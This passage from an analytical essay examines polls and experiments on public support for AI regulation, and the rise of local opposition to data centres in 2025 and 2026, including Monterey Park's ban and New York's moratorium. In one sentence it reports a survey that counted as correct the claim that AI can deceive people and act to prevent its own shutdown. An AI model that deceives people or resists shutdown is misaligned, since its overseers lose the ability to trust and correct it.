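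Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each subject with a balanced account of benefits and risks, and didn't compare AI to medicines or weapons. They have good evidence that the aim of a proposal affects people's choices, but participants didn't choose between specific measures such as testing, a licence or a pause. The same measure can serve more than one aim. For example, a law that required testing could serve safety, and it could also help innovation if it made customers trust AI more.

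### Perceived risk and trust

In that experiment, people who saw more risk in AI had a stronger preference for safety. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) links perceived risk to support for stronger measures, using an earlier American survey of 1,099 adults from May to July 2023.

Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Three statements were about slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation. Three others were about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentience (the capacity to feel) in "robots/AIs". Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI down and 4.7 for the bans, both somewhat above the midpoint of 4.

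The table shows how support differed with each factor, holding constant the other factors and characteristics such as age, gender and politics. All figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. One standard deviation was about 1.6 points on most of these scales.

| One standard deviation more of … | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
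| trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| trust in AI companies | −0.14 | no significant difference |
| trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for the bans. Someone who rated the risks 1.6 points higher than an otherwise similar person supported the bans almost one point more strongly. Trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans once the researchers accounted for perceived risk, perhaps because people who trust the companies also see less danger.

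Bullock and colleagues say that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but the positive figures in the table appear only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI. Before any adjustment, their measure of trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). When they used only the direct question about trust, the correlations were −0.28 and −0.20. People who trust governments often trust companies and AI as well, and people who trust companies and AI tend to oppose limits.

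Their main measure of trust also included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. A person may distrust a government and still believe it could enforce a ban. That belief probably matters separately from trust, since there is little point in supporting a rule nobody can enforce.

According to Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Large majorities wanted more regulation throughout those three years, so trust in business and demand for regulation can't simply have moved in opposite directions.

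As with the thief metaphor and distrust, the survey can't show that perceived risk causes support for bans. The risk score also doesn't show what people were picturing. It averages answers about extinction and about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. One person might have scored highly because they pictured the Terminator, and another because they pictured software that rejects mortgage applications. Three of the four questions referred to "robots/AIs", which suggested robots even to people who would otherwise have thought of a chatbot.

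### People's own pictures and the limits they want

No published study appears to have asked people for their own image of AI and then compared their support for testing, licensing, a pause and a prohibition. Polls about such measures usually give respondents an image of AI in the question, and studies of people's own images usually measure only trust or general attitudes.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over. Interviewers asked those who saw AI as a risk to explain why in their own words. The survey team coded the answers, and the researchers grouped them into five themes: jobs, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and wider effects on society. Interviewers also asked everyone whether there should be legal requirements for AI.

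These data pair people's own concerns with a question about policy, which few other surveys do. Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought existing rules were adequate. But the stated concerns don't show what people pictured. A person who fears losing control could be imagining a robot army or an office where nobody can overrule the computer. The policy question also allowed only yes or no, so someone who wanted a label on chatbots and someone who wanted a worldwide ban would have given the same answer.

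The Future of Life Institute's survey provides less direct evidence. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what AI could already do, and 71% of those with high scores opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of those with low scores. The institute concludes that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards. But the correct answers included that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who pictured AI as a schemer would have got those right without knowing much about it. The score may therefore partly measure whether respondents pictured AI that way, although it also covers harmless abilities such as recommending films.

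The same survey suggests that different groups find different comparisons natural. Regulation "like software" was the most popular approach among men, daily users of AI and people who work in technology, while women ranked heavy regulation first and medicines second. People who write software may well class AI with it, but they may also prefer lighter rules, and software has fewer rules than medicine.

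A pollster could easily tell these explanations apart by asking people what AI is like before reading out any measures, then mentioning medicines to a random half of them. If people who had called AI a tool supported testing only in the half that heard about medicines, the comparison would explain their support. If they supported testing in both halves, pollsters could leave the comparison out.

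## Data centres as the visible form of AI

Besides the killer robots of films and pollsters' comparisons with medicines, many Americans in 2025 and 2026 encountered AI through data centres they could drive past. These buildings are full of networked computers that store and process data. Those that run AI cover large areas of land, use a great deal of electricity and often need water for cooling. As companies built more of them, residents complained about electricity bills, water and land. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes the windowless warehouses as "a physical symbol of wider AI anxiety".

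If people now picture AI as a data centre, that is objectification. Axios also implies that people oppose the buildings because of their fears about AI, but they might dislike any large industrial site near their homes.

### From local projects to the November elections

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that support for data centres fell quickly across three surveys of registered voters. The table gives the share who supported construction, then the share who opposed it.

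| Where the data centre would be | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
| In the voter's local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| Near the voter's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

In early 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centres in their area, which means many early supporters had probably never pictured one.

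Local governments soon began to restrict data centres. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, counted more than 50 counties with bans, almost all temporary, and at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a closed mill. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, stopping permits for up to a year for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul said that data centres threatened to raise utility bills and deplete natural resources. The state had hardly any large data centres at the time, as Izaguirre (2026) notes in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*.

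In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction. Only one town sided with the data centres, according to the CNBC and Bloomberg reports quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for the state to end its sales tax exemption for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after demanding a moratorium. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes a Texan organiser who said rural voters understood that the people closing their schools were also "giving billions to data centers".

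These results make the country look more united than it is, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people have already organised against a project. Texans also had many other reasons to vote for Talarico or Hinojosa.

### Monterey Park, from complaint to ban

Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, was the first in the United States to ban data centres by public vote. The investment firm HMC StratCap wanted to build a data centre of about 250,000 square feet in a business park there. Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers* reports that it would have stood less than 500 feet from the nearest home and used three times as much electricity as the city. The local news organisation LAist reports that many residents learned of the plan only at the end of 2025, from neighbours and social media, and blamed city leaders for not telling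 them.

On 21 January 2026 the city council unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium. Residents complained about noise, air pollution and energy use, and LAist reports that they also questioned why the developer had chosen a mostly Asian and Latino city with many immigrants. The developer promised more than $5 million a year in tax revenue, over 200 construction jobs and a public park. In March the council put a lasting ban on the ballot, and the developer withdrew.

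The ballot question asked whether to prohibit data centres "to protect air quality, drinking water resources and public health" and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates. On 2 June voters approved the ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88%, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Nobody campaigned formally against the ban, and only another public vote can reverse it.

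In *Vote Yes on Measure* (Yang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), the official argument for the ban, all five council members warned of diesel generators, noise, strain on the power grid and a building that would take up valuable land but employ few people. Neither the argument nor the text of the ban mentions AI. The ban covers any building that houses a large group of networked computers for remote users, so it would also apply to one that stored family photographs.

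This is good evidence that a community can reject a data centre for purely local reasons, but it doesn't show that nobody in Monterey Park was worried about AI. A city council controls land use, not how companies train AI models, so a resident who feared AI still had good reason to talk about generators.

### Polls on halting construction

Support for halting construction depends heavily on the question asked. The table compares four polls from 2026: one by Clark and colleagues, one by the consulting firm Milltown Partners that Axios reported, an Oregon poll reported by the broadcaster OPB (2026), and one in *Data Center National Polling* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

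| Poll | What it offered | For a halt | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, US adults, March | a national ban | 35% | 20% against, 45% not sure |
| Milltown Partners, US voters, May | a moratorium on new data centres | 49% | 16% against, 35% neutral or don't know |
| OPB, Oregon voters, July | temporarily blocking AI data centres | 66% | not reported |
| ARI, US voters, July | "a moratorium halting the construction of all new data centers" or "clear rules" | 23% | 57% for clear rules |

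ARI's "clear rules" included transparency, community input and protection against higher bills, so they addressed the main local complaints without stopping construction. A halt to construction, like a ban on more powerful AI, is much less popular when a poll also offers standards.

Clark and colleagues asked people who didn't support a national ban about a state ban, and then a county ban. 52% supported at least one ban. About 10% of the sample supported a ban but also supported a data centre in their own county. They attributed this to confusion, though Maine's governor wanted a similar exception for the town with the closed mill.

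Poll results also differ on how many people oppose a data centre nearby. Milltown Partners, which advises AI companies, found 34% against one near their home in May. A month later, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia, found 65% against one in their local area. Trends measured by a single pollster are more reliable than any one of these figures.

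### Local costs or fear of AI

The simplest way to separate the two motives is to ask opponents for their reasons. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of people surveyed in March 2026 opposed building a data centre where they live "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology". When Gallup asked for reasons in April, half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills, and 16% mentioned pollution. Concerns about AI made up most of the remaining reasons. In the University of Virginia survey, the most common words in opponents' explanations were "water", "resources" and "environment".

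Both surveys mentioned AI in the question, so people could easily have objected to it, but most wrote about something else.

In its April survey, Change Research tested more directly the effect of mentioning AI. Some voters read that data centres power technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)", and others read only that they store information and process data. Nationally, 55% of the first group and 51% of the second opposed construction, a difference that chance could explain. The wording made even less difference to opinions on local projects. But by 2026 many voters may have thought of AI whenever they heard "data centre", as Carpenter's respondents may have pictured the Terminator without reading "killer robots".

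Opinion on data centres can also change when opinion on AI doesn't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. The share of adults who expected AI to be bad for the country did not change significantly (42% in the first survey and 39% in the second). At least 22% of adults (61 minus 39) therefore opposed a local data centre without expecting AI to be bad for the country, which is more than a third of all opponents. Frequent users of AI were much less pessimistic about it than people who never used it, but 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users.

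Opposition from people who live far from data centres is often cited as evidence of a wider fear of AI, though this evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the Milltown poll, only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home, but most people who would object to a landfill don't live beside one either. Data centres can also raise electricity prices for customers many miles away. A Heatmap poll found that more than half of respondents held data centres largely responsible for rising prices.

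Comparisons with other facilities are more informative, but their findings conflict. A Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025 measured support for nearby projects on a scale from 0 to 1. Data centres scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants (0.37) and car factories (0.57). The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) concludes that people judged data centres like other big industrial projects, mainly by how they expected them to affect quality of life. University of Virginia researchers randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people used the data centre to judge the AI industry but weighed the pros and cons of the other three.

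Opinion may have changed between the two studies, as opposition grew a good deal in those months. The Harvard analysis also covered only local factors, such as jobs and pollution, so it could not have detected an objection to AI. By March 2026, Gallup found more opposition to a local data centre than to a local nuclear plant (71% against 53%). Concern about electricity bills might explain the gap, because a data centre adds to the demand for power while a nuclear plant adds to the supply. Fear of accidents and pollution can't easily explain it.

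One poll suggests that some opponents of data centres care about AI itself. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that 57% of likely voters in its June 2026 survey opposed a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, while 38% opposed one with safety guardrails. Someone who objected only to noise or water use would have no reason to change their answer. However, some voters may have assumed that "guardrails" would protect their bills too, and the institute campaigns for AI regulation. Its press release describes the 47% who accepted the regulated data centre as a majority.

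A person can have both motives, and no poll reliably shows what share of people hold each. People cite local costs more often than AI, which seems to be the main reason for a minority and an additional reason for others.

### An experiment on electricity and AI

AI's environmental harms might also change what people think of it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this in a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans. One group read nothing. Others read that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. The rest read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text cited either a scientist or a news article, but the choice of source made almost no difference.

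The table shows how the answers differed from those of people who read nothing, on scales from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | After the text on benefits | After the text on costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | no significant difference | −10.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −4.2, not significant | +5.4 |
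| The government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The text on costs changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The result on regulation also depends on the choice of test. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted an increase, so they tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.027. A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.054, just above the usual threshold. They also report in their abstract that the text on benefits lowered support for regulation, but that difference was significant only for the version that cited a news article.

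The fall in optimism about humanity matters more for the data centre as a symbol of AI, because people who read only about electricity and carbon emissions became gloomier about AI as a whole. If residents react in the same way, a dispute over a data centre could make them dislike AI, and a pollster who later found that they opposed the data centre and disliked AI might wrongly conclude that the dislike of AI came first. The Annenberg figures suggest that any such national effect was small in the first half of 2026, since opposition to data centres rose without a rise in pessimism about AI.

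The experiment didn't test the image of a data centre, because the texts never mentioned one. Its questions covered environmental rules for AI companies, but not testing AI models or halting construction.

### What kind of risk the building represents

The pollsters, economists and political scientists who conducted these studies did not use Moscovici's theory. Calling the data centre an objectification of AI means applying the theory to surveys they designed for other purposes.

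Their surveys also show only that some people think of AI when a data centre is mentioned. Objectification requires the reverse, that people think of a data centre when they hear "AI". *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) has the same limitation, because it analyses Reddit discussions of data centre projects. None of Cheng and colleagues' twenty groups of metaphors was about data centres, but they finished collecting answers in August 2024, before most of these disputes. The data centre is clearly a symbol of AI for journalists and some politicians, but it is still uncertain whether it has become one for the public.

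The evidence of anchoring is better. Residents of Monterey Park treated the data centre as they might have treated a polluting factory, asking about fumes, noise, jobs and why the developer had picked their city. Many people also objected to who was in charge, as Europeans did when they brought up mad cow disease in answer to researchers' questions about GM food. In ARI's poll, 80% agreed that large technology companies had too much power over local communities when negotiating over data centres.

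The image of AI as a factory that uses too much water covers only some of AI's risks. It has little to do with autonomous weapons or human extinction, and the remedies it suggests are planning rules, fairer utility bills and a choice of site. In the Oregon poll, 89% wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models, while 66% would temporarily block data centre construction. New York's moratorium gives the state up to a year to write rules that protect the environment and the power grid. Companies can build again once those rules are in place, even if the AI that will run in the data centres has not been tested.
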